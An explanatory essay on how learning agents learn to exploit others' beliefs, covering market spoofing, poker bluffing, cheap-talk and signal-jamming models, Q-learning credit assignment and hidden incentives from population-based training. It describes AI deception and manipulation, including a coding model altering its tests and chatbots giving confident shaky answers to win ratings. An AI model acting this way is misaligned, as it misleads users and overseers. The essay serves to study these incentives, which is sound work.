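# How learning agents come to exploit their influence on what others believe

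## What it means to exploit another's beliefs

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour through experience. Many such agents work among people or other programs whose choices depend on what they believe. An agent can sometimes do better by changing those beliefs, even if nobody designed it to. Human traders do this too, and a single trade is enough to show how it works.

Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares for more than $10.00, the highest current bid. The exchange publishes a limit order book, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The trader adds an offer to buy 20,000 shares at $9.99, which won't trade while other buyers are bidding $10.00. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand, expect the price to rise, and raise their own bids to $10.05. The trader sells the 1,000 shares at that price, cancels the large offer, and earns $50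 more than the original bid would have brought.

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. It works because traders react to changes in the order book in real time, as *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) explains. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) programmed a simulated trader to spoof in much this way. As the market rises, the program also raises its false bids, keeping them close enough to the market price to influence other traders but never so close that they are filled.

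The trader could be a person or a program, and the field has its own terms for describing a program. The agent is whatever chooses the actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and might include "when holding shares at a low price, display a large bid." Reward is the number that training is meant to maximize, here profit. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. A belief is what a participant expects or takes to be true, as shown by its forecasts, statements or choices, such as the bids at $10.05. A program that forecasts the next price from the order book has beliefs in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. The observer is the participant whose beliefs the agent's actions can change.

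### The belief route

The trader gained the $50 through the belief route, which has four steps. The agent acts (the trader displayed an order), an observer's belief changes (other traders came to expect a higher price), the observer responds differently as a result (they bid more), and that response raises the agent's reward. The route fails if any step is missing, for instance if the other traders ignore the order book, or if they believe it but have no money to bid with.

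The same links also occur outside exchanges. In poker, a player with a weak hand bets heavily, the others conclude that the hand is strong and fold, and the bettor takes the pot. A video feed can draw a viewer into a long series until the hours already spent seem a reason to finish it. The viewer then keeps watching, which adds to the watch time that the feed's training rewards. A chatbot whose training rewards high ratings can give a shaky answer in a confident tone, and the user then takes the answer to be correct and rates it highly.

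Definitions of machine deception describe a special case of this path. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) borrow theirs from the biology of animal signals. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller, and the response would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. They add that withholding a signal can also count. The benefit condition separates deception from error, so a false statement that does the agent no good is a mistake. For a program, benefit can simply mean higher reward.

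*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets out nearly the same chain of signal, belief, action and benefit, and also aims to avoid any claim about intentions. But it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, whether or not the receiver's belief is false. This requirement is slightly awkward in a definition meant to avoid mental states, and for a simple trading program, the older test of whether the belief is false is easier to apply. An agent can profit from influencing others' beliefs without meeting either condition, for example by choosing which true things they learn.

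### Effects that bypass belief

Agents also change what happens around them without changing anyone's beliefs. A buyer who takes every share on offer at $10.01 raises the lowest asking price to $10.02, even if no other trader notices the purchase.

Farmer and Zamani, in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, found a way to measure this part. An exchange matches orders by fixed rules, so the same sequence of orders always produces the same prices. Using records of three heavily traded London stocks from 2000 to 2002, they deleted one order at a time, ran all the others through the rules unchanged, and compared the resulting price with the real one. They called the difference the order's mechanical impact, and the rest of the price change that followed the order its informational impact. For AstraZeneca shares, the mechanical impact of an order that traded at once began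 at about 0.17 of the average gap between the best buying and selling prices, then shrank towards zero. The total impact meanwhile grew to a little over 0.3 of that gap, so the lasting impact came through other people's orders.

Belief may not explain all of that remainder. Traders do read one another's trades as signs of private information, but news can also lead many investors to buy at the same moment without paying attention to one another. Farmer and Zamani could not separate the two explanations with their data and thought both were likely at work. Spoofing is a clearer case of influence through belief, because a bid placed just below the best one uses up no supply and doesn't change the best prices when it appears. Nearly all of its effect must therefore come from how others respond.

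Outside markets, what counts as exploiting another's beliefs is less settled. A program that overwrites the file containing its own test score gets its reward without anyone believing anything. Chen and colleagues, however, allow the receiver of a signal to be an evaluation system, and they count a coding model that alters its tests as deceptive. Under the definition of belief used here, that label fits only if a person or another program then takes the test result as evidence that the code is good.

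### Influence, gain, dependence and intent

When people say that a program "manipulates" its users, they may be making any of four claims:

1. Influence: the agent's actions change what observers believe.
2. Gain: the change in belief raises the agent's reward.
3. Dependence: the agent behaves as it does because of that gain, and would have a different policy if the changed belief brought it nothing.
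4. Intent: the agent acts in order to mislead, by way of a plan in which the observer's false belief plays a part.

Each needs its own evidence, because each can be true while the next is false.

A pension fund that actually wants a million shares can lose money by influencing what other traders believe. They infer from its buying that somebody thinks the stock is worth having, so they raise their prices, and the fund pays more for the rest of its order. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) directly compares honest traders, who try to avoid this price change because it costs them money, with spoofers, who profit from it. Large investors split their orders into small pieces partly to reduce this influence.

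Some agents also have nothing to gain from their influence. In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from an agent's action to the things it affects and from those things to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) includes a diagram in which the agent can change a variable that has no arrow to its reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to control that variable, however much its actions affect it.

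A system that benefits from a change in people's beliefs can look as if it is exploiting them, even when its behavior doesn't depend on the benefit. Suppose a video site simply lists new uploads by date. One month many of the uploads are cooking lessons, and viewers come to believe that they could learn to cook and watch far more than before. The site's watch time rises because its users have changed, but it would have ordered the list the same way if they had all left. Chen and colleagues give a chatbot version, in which a model invents a reference because it lacks the real one and the user happens to be impressed. Even a system that learns and has an incentive to exploit beliefs may never act on that incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual reasons: too little data or training, too small a model, or training that settles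 on a different policy that is merely adequate.

Chen and colleagues propose three signs by which an outside observer could recognise dependence: the signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, it recurs and strengthens in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it works through the receiver's belief and action. The link to payoff matters most. Recurrence alone proves little, since a list of videos ordered by date would produce the same effect every time the same videos arrived.

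The literature disagrees about what, beyond dependence, counts as intent. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that doesn't require looking inside the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have suited it just as well, had that action been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which was inside. He intended to get the money, because he would not have set the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car were going to be wrecked anyway. By the same test, the spoofer intended the other traders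 to raise their bids, because the false order would have been pointless if they were going to raise them regardless.

On this reading, intent comes very close to dependence. Ward and colleagues also give a version that looks only at whether behaviour changes once the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its surroundings and switches policy only for strictly more reward. (*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) likewise defines belief and intention only in terms of behaviour.) Real systems don't meet these conditions, so the behavioural test can mislead, as it does in one of Ward and colleagues' trials with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied naively,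 the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user bomb-making. More likely, the added sentence made it clear what the text was, and this triggered the refusal.

There is good reason, then, to use the word intent only for the planning sense and to treat dependence separately. Dependence is enough to make the behaviour systematic and to predict that it will continue as long as it is rewarded. Courts have their own tests of intent, which match neither exactly. Intent can also exist without influence, as with a liar whom nobody believes.

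### Discovery without understanding

Byrd replaced the hand-programmed spoofer with an agent that learned from profit alone, and reports that it "independently discovers" spoofing. "Discovers" is fair if it means only that the agent found the strategy. The agent used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that needs only a label for each situation and each available action. For every pair of situation and action, it stores a running estimate of future reward. Byrd's market represented each situation with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held shares, whether selling now would meet its profit target, and whether it had unfilled orders open, but none of these facts described what another trader expected.

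Such an agent can learn spoofing in small steps. Early in training it acts nearly at random, and eventually it happens to place a low bid while holding shares, see the price rise, and sell. The profit raises the stored number for selling in that situation. Later the agent places a low bid again and reaches the same situation, which now has a high value, so the number for placing the bid rises too. This happens even though the bid itself earns nothing and, in Byrd's market, every order cost a small fee. How far value passes back along such a chain depends on the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts. After enough repetitions, the policy produces the whole sequence. The profit depended on the other traders' beliefs, but the agent observed the effects of those beliefs only through the price.

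Pluribus, a poker program built by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. According to Facebook (2019), it learned by playing copies of itself, starting from random play and using no human games. After each simulated hand, the algorithm worked out how much better or worse the alternatives to each decision would have done, and it made the better ones more likely. Pluribus learned to bluff this way. *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which it held a weak ace and two and bet its last $6,550. Linus Loeliger, one of the best players in the world, folded a pair of kings that would have won. Noam Brown, one of the program's creators, said that when the bot bluffs "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest" (BBC, quoted in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither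 shaken nor stirred*).

Brown is right about the training, but Pluribus does not rely on trial and error alone. In training it played against copies of itself, so it could calculate what would have happened if it had bet differently. During play it also tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current point with each hand it might hold. An opponent who knew its strategy could infer the same probabilities from its bets. They therefore represent what an observer could believe, though not what any particular observer does believe, and Pluribus does not adjust to the habits of the people at the table.

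The most extreme case is an agent that works out another's beliefs in order to change them. *Attention to Entropic Communication* (2023) models a sender, Alice, who is willing to lie to a receiver, Bob. Let g(s, a) be the rate at which Bob's satisfaction changes as he adjusts his action a, when the world is in state s. Bob does not know s, so he chooses the action at which the average of g, over all the states he thinks possible, is zero. Alice wants him to choose a different action, a*, so she composes a message that makes his average of g(s, a*) zero and hopes that he then picks a*. To do this, she has to know what Bob wants and how her message will change his beliefs.

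The Q-learner needed none of this knowledge, but it needed a great many attempts on traders who kept reacting in the same way. Alice can succeed with her first message if her picture of Bob is accurate, and she can work out a new lie for a new receiver. Finding no model of other minds inside an agent therefore makes planned deception less likely, but it does not rule out deception learned through trial and error.

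Language models blur the contrast because they can write out a plan about another person on request. In another of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 had instructions to make a user say "banana", to expect this only after the user had said "monkey", and to write down its reasoning. It wrote that "monkey" had to come first, then hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Its plan explicitly depended on the user's response. Chen and colleagues point out that such reasoning may only accompany the message that follows it rather than produce it, so a written plan is evidence of intent but not proof.

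## When observers can be misled and when they adjust

Whether an agent discovers a deception by chance or plans it, how much it gains depends on how its observers form their beliefs. Some observers follow a fixed rule and react to the same signal in the same way, even when doing so has repeatedly hurt them. Others know the agent's policy and reason correctly about what each signal implies. Most people and many programs fall between these two, since they don't know the policy but learn from experience. A simplified hand of poker shows the difference.

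### One bet, two opponents

The pot starts at 1. The agent is equally likely to have a strong hand, which is sure to win, or a weak one, which is sure to lose, and the opponent can't see which. The agent can bet 1 or decline to bet. If it declines, the players compare hands. If it bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1, after which the better hand takes everything.

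If the opponent calls a bluff, it wins 2, which is the pot plus the agent's bet. If it calls a strong hand, it loses 1. When a share q of the agent's bets are bluffs, a call earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, which is zero when q is one third. The opponent should always fold if the agent bluffs less than this, and always call if it bluffs more.

When the agent bluffs, it wins the pot of 1 if the opponent folds and loses its bet of 1 if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, the agent earns (1 − c) − c, or 1 − 2c, on average from a bluff, which is zero when c is one half. Giving up with a weak hand also earns zero, so the agent has no reason to bluff more or less often against an opponent who calls half the time.

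Together these numbers give the equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The agent bets all its strong hands and half its weak ones, so one third of its bets are bluffs, and the opponent calls half the time. The opponent correctly believes that a bet has a one in three chance of being a bluff, but the agent still profits from the opponent's uncertainty. Its bluffs earn nothing on average, but they make the opponent call sometimes, which raises the value of a strong hand from 1 to 1.5. Over both kinds of hand the agent averages 0.75 a deal, compared with 0.5 if it never bluffed and the opponent knew it.

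Suppose instead that the opponent calls only 30% of the time, whatever the agent does. Each bluff now earns 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the best policy is to bluff with every weak hand. Strong hands earn slightly less than before, 1.3, because fewer bets get called, but the average rises to 0.85. Half of all bets are now bluffs, so an opponent who noticed could make an average of 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 per call. Because this opponent never notices, the agent can keep profiting from its bluffs for as long as the game lasts.

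An agent that learns from reward alone would easily find the always-bluff policy. If the opponent calls exactly half the time, the agent would have much more trouble finding the equilibrium, because every rate of bluffing then earns the same. Bluffing stays at one third when the opponent can be expected to respond to any change, and a fixed opponent will not respond.

### Observers who expect manipulation

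Economic theory mostly assumes that observers know the agent's strategy and reason correctly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of talk between people with different interests. In its model, an adviser knows something that a decision maker doesn't, and sends a message that nobody can check and that has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff.

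In the usual example, the adviser sees a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker wants to choose an action as close to x as possible, while the adviser wants the action to be x + b, where the bias b is 0.1. If the decision maker took reports at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. A decision maker who knew this would subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and exact reports would soon become uninformative.

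A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the decision maker responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so doesn't care which word to use. The adviser prefers "low" for any smaller x and "high" for any larger x, and so never gains by lying. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium divides the possibilities into ranges like this. They also showed that, under further assumptions, the adviser reveals more in the best equilibrium for both sides as their interests get closer. In the example, the adviser's messages carry no information once b, the gap between the two sides' preferred actions, reaches 0.25. The decision maker loses detail, but doesn't end up with beliefs that are wrong on average.

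Manipulation can also continue undiminished when everyone sees through it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models company managers who can raise this year's earnings by skimping on investments that outsiders can't see, such as attention to clients. Doing so reduces next year's earnings. Investors use earnings to forecast the company's future, but they know how much managers inflate the figures and subtract exactly that amount. Managers inflate anyway, because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest company's earnings and undervalue it. Economists call this signal jamming, and Stein took the method from earlier models by Holmström and by Fudenberg and Tirole.

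The model also gives the size of the damage. Managers go on inflating until the last extra dollar reported this year costs the company

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

dollars next year. Here r is the discount rate on the company's shares, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers sell each year, and α is the weight investors give to the latest earnings. With r at 10%, π at 20% and α at one half, managers will give up $2.75 next year to show one more dollar now, when anything above $1.10 is a waste. If investors ignored current earnings altogether (α = 0), the figure would drop to about $1.38. It would still exceed $1.10, because managers who sell some shares escape part of next year's loss. The remaining $1.37 comes from the belief route.

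Investors hold no false beliefs here, but the managers' behaviour still depends heavily on how investors form their beliefs, so a researcher who checked only for false beliefs would miss the problem. Each manager does better by inflating than by being the only one to stop, but no better than if managers could convincingly promise not to inflate.

*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows that spoofing can be profitable even when its target knows exactly how common it is. In the model, the target is a market maker, a dealer who quotes prices for buying and selling and sets them to break even on average. Some traders know what the asset is worth, and others trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. Honest traders sometimes cancel an order because their needs change. A spoofer who wants to buy places an order to sell, cancels it, and then buys.

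Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth $99 or $101, and half the traders know which. Someone who places only a buy order has a 50% chance of being informed, so the dealer charges $100.50. A cancelled sell order followed by a purchase is harder to interpret. The right price is $100 if two honest traders placed the orders, because the evidence cancels out, but $100.50 if one spoofer placed both, because that trader wanted to buy all along.

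The dealer has to weigh these possibilities. Say that 20% of traders can spoof and all of them do, and that honest traders cancel half their orders. The probability of meeting a spoofer who wants to buy is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the asset is worth $101, three quarters of honest traders place buy orders (all of the informed and half of the rest) and one quarter place sell orders, so the probability of a sell order followed by a buy order is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. It is the same if the asset is worth $99. Multiplying by the 80% share of honest traders and the 50% chance of cancelling gives 0.075. The probability that the trader is a spoofer is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.075), or four in seven, and the dealer charges about $100.29.

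The spoofer saves 21 cents even though the dealer has made no mistake. A dealer who took every cancelled order as sincere would have charged $100, so the dealer's suspicion removes more than half of the gain. Honest buyers bear some of the cost, since one who arrives after a genuine cancellation also pays $100.29 instead of $100.

The gain shrinks as more traders spoof. If only a quarter of those able to spoof did so, the same calculation would give a saving of 37.5 cents. The gain also depends on innocent cancellations, because without them every cancelled order would identify a spoofer and spoofing would earn nothing. Williams and Skrzypacz find that spoofing leaves prices further from the asset's true value, widens the gap between buying and selling prices, and makes returns more volatile. When they add a penalty for getting caught, spoofing is most common when the share of informed traders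 is moderate, because orders hardly move the price when very few traders are informed, and a sale followed by a purchase looks suspicious in itself when very many are.

Their model leaves out the limit order book because models in which informed traders place limit orders can rarely be solved by hand. They expect the same forces to operate in a limit order book, as long as some orders that carry real information are cancelled for innocent reasons.

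### Observers who learn

Few real observers know an agent's policy, but many can find out that their own reactions are costing them money. In the betting game, an opponent who starts by calling 30% of the time and learns will see that calls are profitable and call more often. Once the rate passes one half, bluffs lose money, and an agent that is also learning stops bluffing. The agent then bets only with strong hands, so the opponent goes back to folding, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Their strategies may settle or keep cycling, depending on how the two learn and how fast.

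Both outcomes appear in experiments with the adviser game. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the adviser with a Q-learning program. The decision maker still reasoned perfectly, knowing the program's current policy at every step and responding optimally. They proved that when the two sides' interests differ by more than a tiny amount, the program never settles on any of Sobel and Crawford's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, its policy cycled. The program used the same message for all the highest values of x. For a lower value, it learned to send the message used for a slightly higher one, the decision maker discounted that message, and the program moved up again. This left the lowest message almost unused, so it stopped conveying information, and the program began using it for values near the middle.

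The program was therefore always exaggerating, but never successfully for long. Its messages still carried more information than in the best fixed equilibrium, and both sides ended up better off. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), both sides learned by reinforcement and did converge to equilibrium play, with messages that became less informative as the bias grew. The contrast suggests that the details of learning matter a good deal, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which detail is responsible. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a decision maker who learns more slowly than the adviser would fare worse, because the adviser would be adapting to reactions that were already out of date. A sufficiently capable agent might also exploit its opponent's learning by steering it.

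Traders can also adjust by no longer looking at the order book. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated exchange to test whether they would, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer paper. In the 2021 paper, 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security whose underlying value fluctuates around a long-run average. Each trader gets a noisy reading of that value and has private reasons to hold more or less of the security. There are nine kinds of market, which differ in how sharply the value moves and how noisy the readings are.

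Some traders ignore the order book, estimate the asset's value themselves and demand a random profit margin. Others learn from the book. They use the orders placed during the last few trades to estimate the chance that an order at each price would be filled, then choose the price with the best expected profit. The spoofer follows a fixed rule of keeping a bid for 200 units one price step below the best genuine bid, and moves it whenever the best bid changes. The buy side normally holds about 12 or 30 units. The simulation makes the spoofer fast enough that nobody ever trades with it. Traders who learn from the book take the mass of unfilled bids as evidence that low bids fail, so they bid more.

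Wang and colleagues first found a mix of strategies that was an approximate equilibrium without a spoofer. Keeping that mix fixed, they ran each market twice, once with the spoofer and once without, using the same arrivals and information. Spoofing raised prices in every market that contained learners, and raised them more with 28 traders than with 65. The increase tended to grow when most traders were learners, because each learner's higher bids reinforced the others' mistake. When learners were in the minority, the traders who ignored the order book pulled prices back.

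As a result, the learners' combined surplus (cash plus the final value of their holdings) fell by 184 on average in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19 and 40. These changes are small compared with the total possible gains from trade, about 18,400 and 43,500. The spoofer also gained little from spoofing. In the smaller markets, a version that bought one unit, spoofed and then sold made 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing.

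The traders then got to choose again, knowing that a spoofer was present. Each could pick from eleven strategies, seven that ignored the book and four that learned from it. Counting both market sizes there were 18 settings, and without a spoofer 16 of them had at least one equilibrium in which some traders learned from the book. With a spoofer, 14 still did. The share of learners usually fell: in the larger markets with moderate swings in value and precise readings, it went from 57% to between 41% and 50%. (It occasionally rose, as in one of the smaller markets, where it went from 87% to 97%.)

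Some traders keep learning from the order book because it is useful even when part of it is false. In the smaller markets with moderate swings and moderately noisy readings, total surplus was about 17,900 when some traders used the book and nobody spoofed. With a spoofer, it was between 17,500 and 17,900, depending on the equilibrium. It was only about 16,800 when everyone ignored the book. Traders who stopped using the book would avoid a small loss but give up a larger gain, so the spoofer still has traders to mislead.

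Adjusting the learning strategy works much better than giving it up. Wang and colleagues offered traders a version that skips a single price level in the book, so they only had to know where false orders were likely to be, without having to recognise them. Skipping the second-best level, where the false bids sit, cost learners almost nothing in honest markets. In spoofed markets, it raised their profits and nearly eliminated the price distortion. The spoofer could move its bids further down, but they had less effect there. In one market, against ordinary learners, spoofing just behind the best bid added 42 to the spoofer's profit, while spoofing behind the second-best added only 11. When traders could choose which level to skip, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total surplus.

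How long the spoofer's advantage lasts thus depends on which adjustments the experimenters allow. The paired runs by Wang and colleagues show only that a spoofer can take money from traders who never change their strategy. Letting traders choose among eleven strategies reduced the problem, and adding one strategy well suited to countering spoofing almost removed it. Real traders and spoofers might also think of strategies that the experiments did not include.

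The same caution applies to trading agents that learn to spoof on their own, as Byrd's did, when the traders around them react the same way throughout training. Such a result shows that agents can learn to exploit observers, but to show that the exploitation lasts, an experiment has to let the observers learn too and then measure how much the agent still gains.

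## How training rewards influence over others

Byrd's simulated trader learned to spoof because Q-learning passed credit for a profitable sale back to the false bid that came before it. The formula that passes back this credit can also be used to work out when a misleading order is worth its cost.

### How credit reaches an earlier action

Write Q(s, a) for the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action the agent corrects it:

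Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The immediate reward is r, the agent's next situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate stored for any action a′ available there. The discount factor is γ, and the learning rate α, from 0 to 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent wants to sell some shares, and its reward is measured relative to their fair price, so an honest sale earns 0. Displaying a misleading order costs 2, in fees and in the risk that somebody trades with it. Other traders raise their bids in response, and at the next step the agent sells for 5 more than the shares are worth. Once the agent's value estimates converge, selling at the raised price has a value of 5, and displaying the order has a value of −2 + 5γ, where γ is the discount factor. Displaying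 the order therefore has a higher value than the honest sale only if γ exceeds 0.4.

The agent needs several attempts to learn this. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and start every estimate at zero. On the first attempt, the estimate for the order falls to −1, because the agent has paid the cost and has not yet learned that selling at a raised price is worth anything. The sale then raises the estimate for selling at a raised price to 2.5. The honest sale still looks better than the order, so an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never place the order again. Learning programs usually take a random action now and then, so the agent may try the order again. The order's estimate rises to −0.375 on the second attempt and 0.5 on the third, and eventually approaches 2.5.

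A slower reaction reduces the credit the order receives. If the reward of 5 arrives k steps after the order, it counts for 5γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the order is still worthwhile after a delay of eight steps but not nine. With γ = 0.99, it is worthwhile after a delay of up to 91 steps.

Sceptical observers weaken it too. If they discount the signal by a share d, so that prices rise by only 1 − d times as much, the later gain is 5(1 − d). Without time discounting (γ = 1), the order is worth 3 − 5d, which reaches zero at d = 0.6. In general, the order has positive value when γ(1 − d) exceeds 0.4, so impatience in the agent and distrust in the market have the same effect on what the agent learns.

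### What has to be in place

The example works because four conditions hold:

1. The agent's reward depends on how others respond later.
2. The learning process spans the delay before that response.
3. The available actions include some that change what others believe.
4. The others respond to the agent during training.

Training on historical data usually removes the last of these. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes market replay, by far the most common way to test a trading program, in which a simulator feeds the program recorded orders in their original sequence. If the program displays a misleading bid, the next genuine bid is still the one recorded that day, so the misleading order costs 2, brings in nothing, and has a value of −2 at any discount factor. The paper's own replay system matched the program's purchases against recorded offers,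 so a large purchase could still use up shares and move the price. Replay can therefore preserve mechanical impact while removing informational impact.

Another fault of replay, as Balch and colleagues point out, is that a program may learn to exploit price histories that would never have occurred if the market had reacted to it. They also describe interactive simulation, which surrounds the program with dozens or thousands of artificial traders that react to what it does. This removes the fault, but nobody can be sure that the artificial traders behave realistically, and the program can again learn to spoof.

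The protection that replay offers also depends on what the records contain. If they include an earlier program's misleading orders and the price rises that followed, Q-learning can learn to value such orders without placing any. A program trained safely on replay can also learn to spoof after release if it keeps learning from live trades.

### Short-sighted learners under selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to zero can fail to stop an agent from investing in later reactions. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's future inputs caused by its own outputs, such as when a news site drives away some of its readers. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They built two "unit tests", tasks simple enough that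 a learner should act on the incentive if its training reveals it at all.

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 1 in the next round. Cooperating, like giving the misleading order, therefore sacrifices immediate reward for a later gain, and it is worthwhile when γ exceeds 0.5. With γ at zero, the agent should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 a round and constant cooperation earns 0. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because a supposedly short-sighted agent is acting on later consequences.

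Agents trained by REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, with γ at zero almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer process that trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward in the last round of the interval. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and with large populations and short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

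Suppose the interval is ten rounds. A steady cooperator scores 0 in the last round and a steady defector scores −0.5, so the outer process copies the cooperator. Neither learner gave any weight to the future, but the outer process compared them after their earlier choices had affected their scores. It therefore favoured the learner whose choices had lowered its immediate reward but raised its later score.

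Cooperation appeared even when the outer process compared learners after every round, which is harder to explain. Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the outer process copies it over a neighbour. The copy now earns 0.5 from the neighbour's earlier cooperation, while the original defector drops to −0.5. Following the reward table for a few more rounds shows that both defectors then earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer process replaces the defectors one at a time. Each replacement scores −1 in its first round because it inherits a defector's past, but the process only overwrites it with another cooperator. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current policy is a clue to its circumstances.

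Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. With REINFORCE as the outer process, maximising total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. The longer horizon was enough to produce cooperation without copying winners.

The other experiment used Q-learning with γ at zero and no outer process. The agent could not see its own last move, so it tracked only its average reward from defecting and its average reward from cooperating. If its last moves were evenly mixed, these averages would be 0 and −0.5 respectively, and it would defect. But the agent repeated its preferred action most of the time, so most defections followed defections and earned −0.5, while most cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. In the other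 runs it always defected. Some of the failures to defect persisted when the experimenters extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, although they had no proof that these would last forever.

The failures needed a contrived start, in which each agent began as if it had just cooperated, with an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −0.5. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The failures also depended on the agent being unable to see its last move. An agent that could see it would compare actions within a single row of the table, where defecting always earns 0.5 more.

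Q-learners can also end up cooperating with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) gave two of them $2 each and let them choose whether to invest it in a shared pool, which grew by a factor g between 1 and 2 and was then split equally. With g at 1.5, both get $3 if both invest and $2 if neither does, but each gets more by keeping its money, whatever the other does. The learners had no memory of past play and so could not punish each other, yet they cooperated in cycles over a wide range of g. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) adds that cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation when g was 1.6 or less. A shorter horizon therefore helped in this game, but the one-round failures show that it can't be relied on alone.

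In the other unit test, a program is scored only on how accurately it guesses two random numbers. Each number averages zero, so the best guess is zero for both. If the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but makes the next round easier. Ordinary training kept the guess near zero, but population-based training with many learners often raised it, which made the program's surroundings more predictable.

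### A simulated news site

Neither unit test contains an observer with beliefs. Krueger and colleagues came closer to one with a simulated news site that has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network sees which type of user has arrived, chooses the top article, and learns only to predict which article the user will click. Showing an article at the top makes that type of user slightly more interested in its topic, which roughly models the finding that people are more likely to believe a story they have seen before. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

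The network could become more accurate by predicting better, by making users' interests more predictable, or by losing the users who were hard to predict. The experiment compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained with population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. Over 20 matched trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, changed the audience faster, and changed users' interests faster and further. A single type of user typically came to dominate the site's audience within a few hundred steps.

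Users in this simulation change regardless of what the network learns, so change alone isn't evidence of an incentive to change them. Networks that predict well might also change users more as a by-product. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same accuracy. Those from population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy but less below it. This is decent evidence that selection rewarded the change, but it isn't conclusive, because a network's accuracy partly depends on how far its audience has already narrowed. Driving users away also doesn't involve changing their beliefs. Only the growing interest in repeated topics resembles a change in belief, and the simulation represents that interest as a tendency to click, with no separate record of what users think is true.

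The pattern held for other settings as long as the audience began roughly evenly mixed and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. Later simulations model changing preferences in more detail.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next in that copy. Since the outer process compares learners with one another, helping a rival is a disadvantage.

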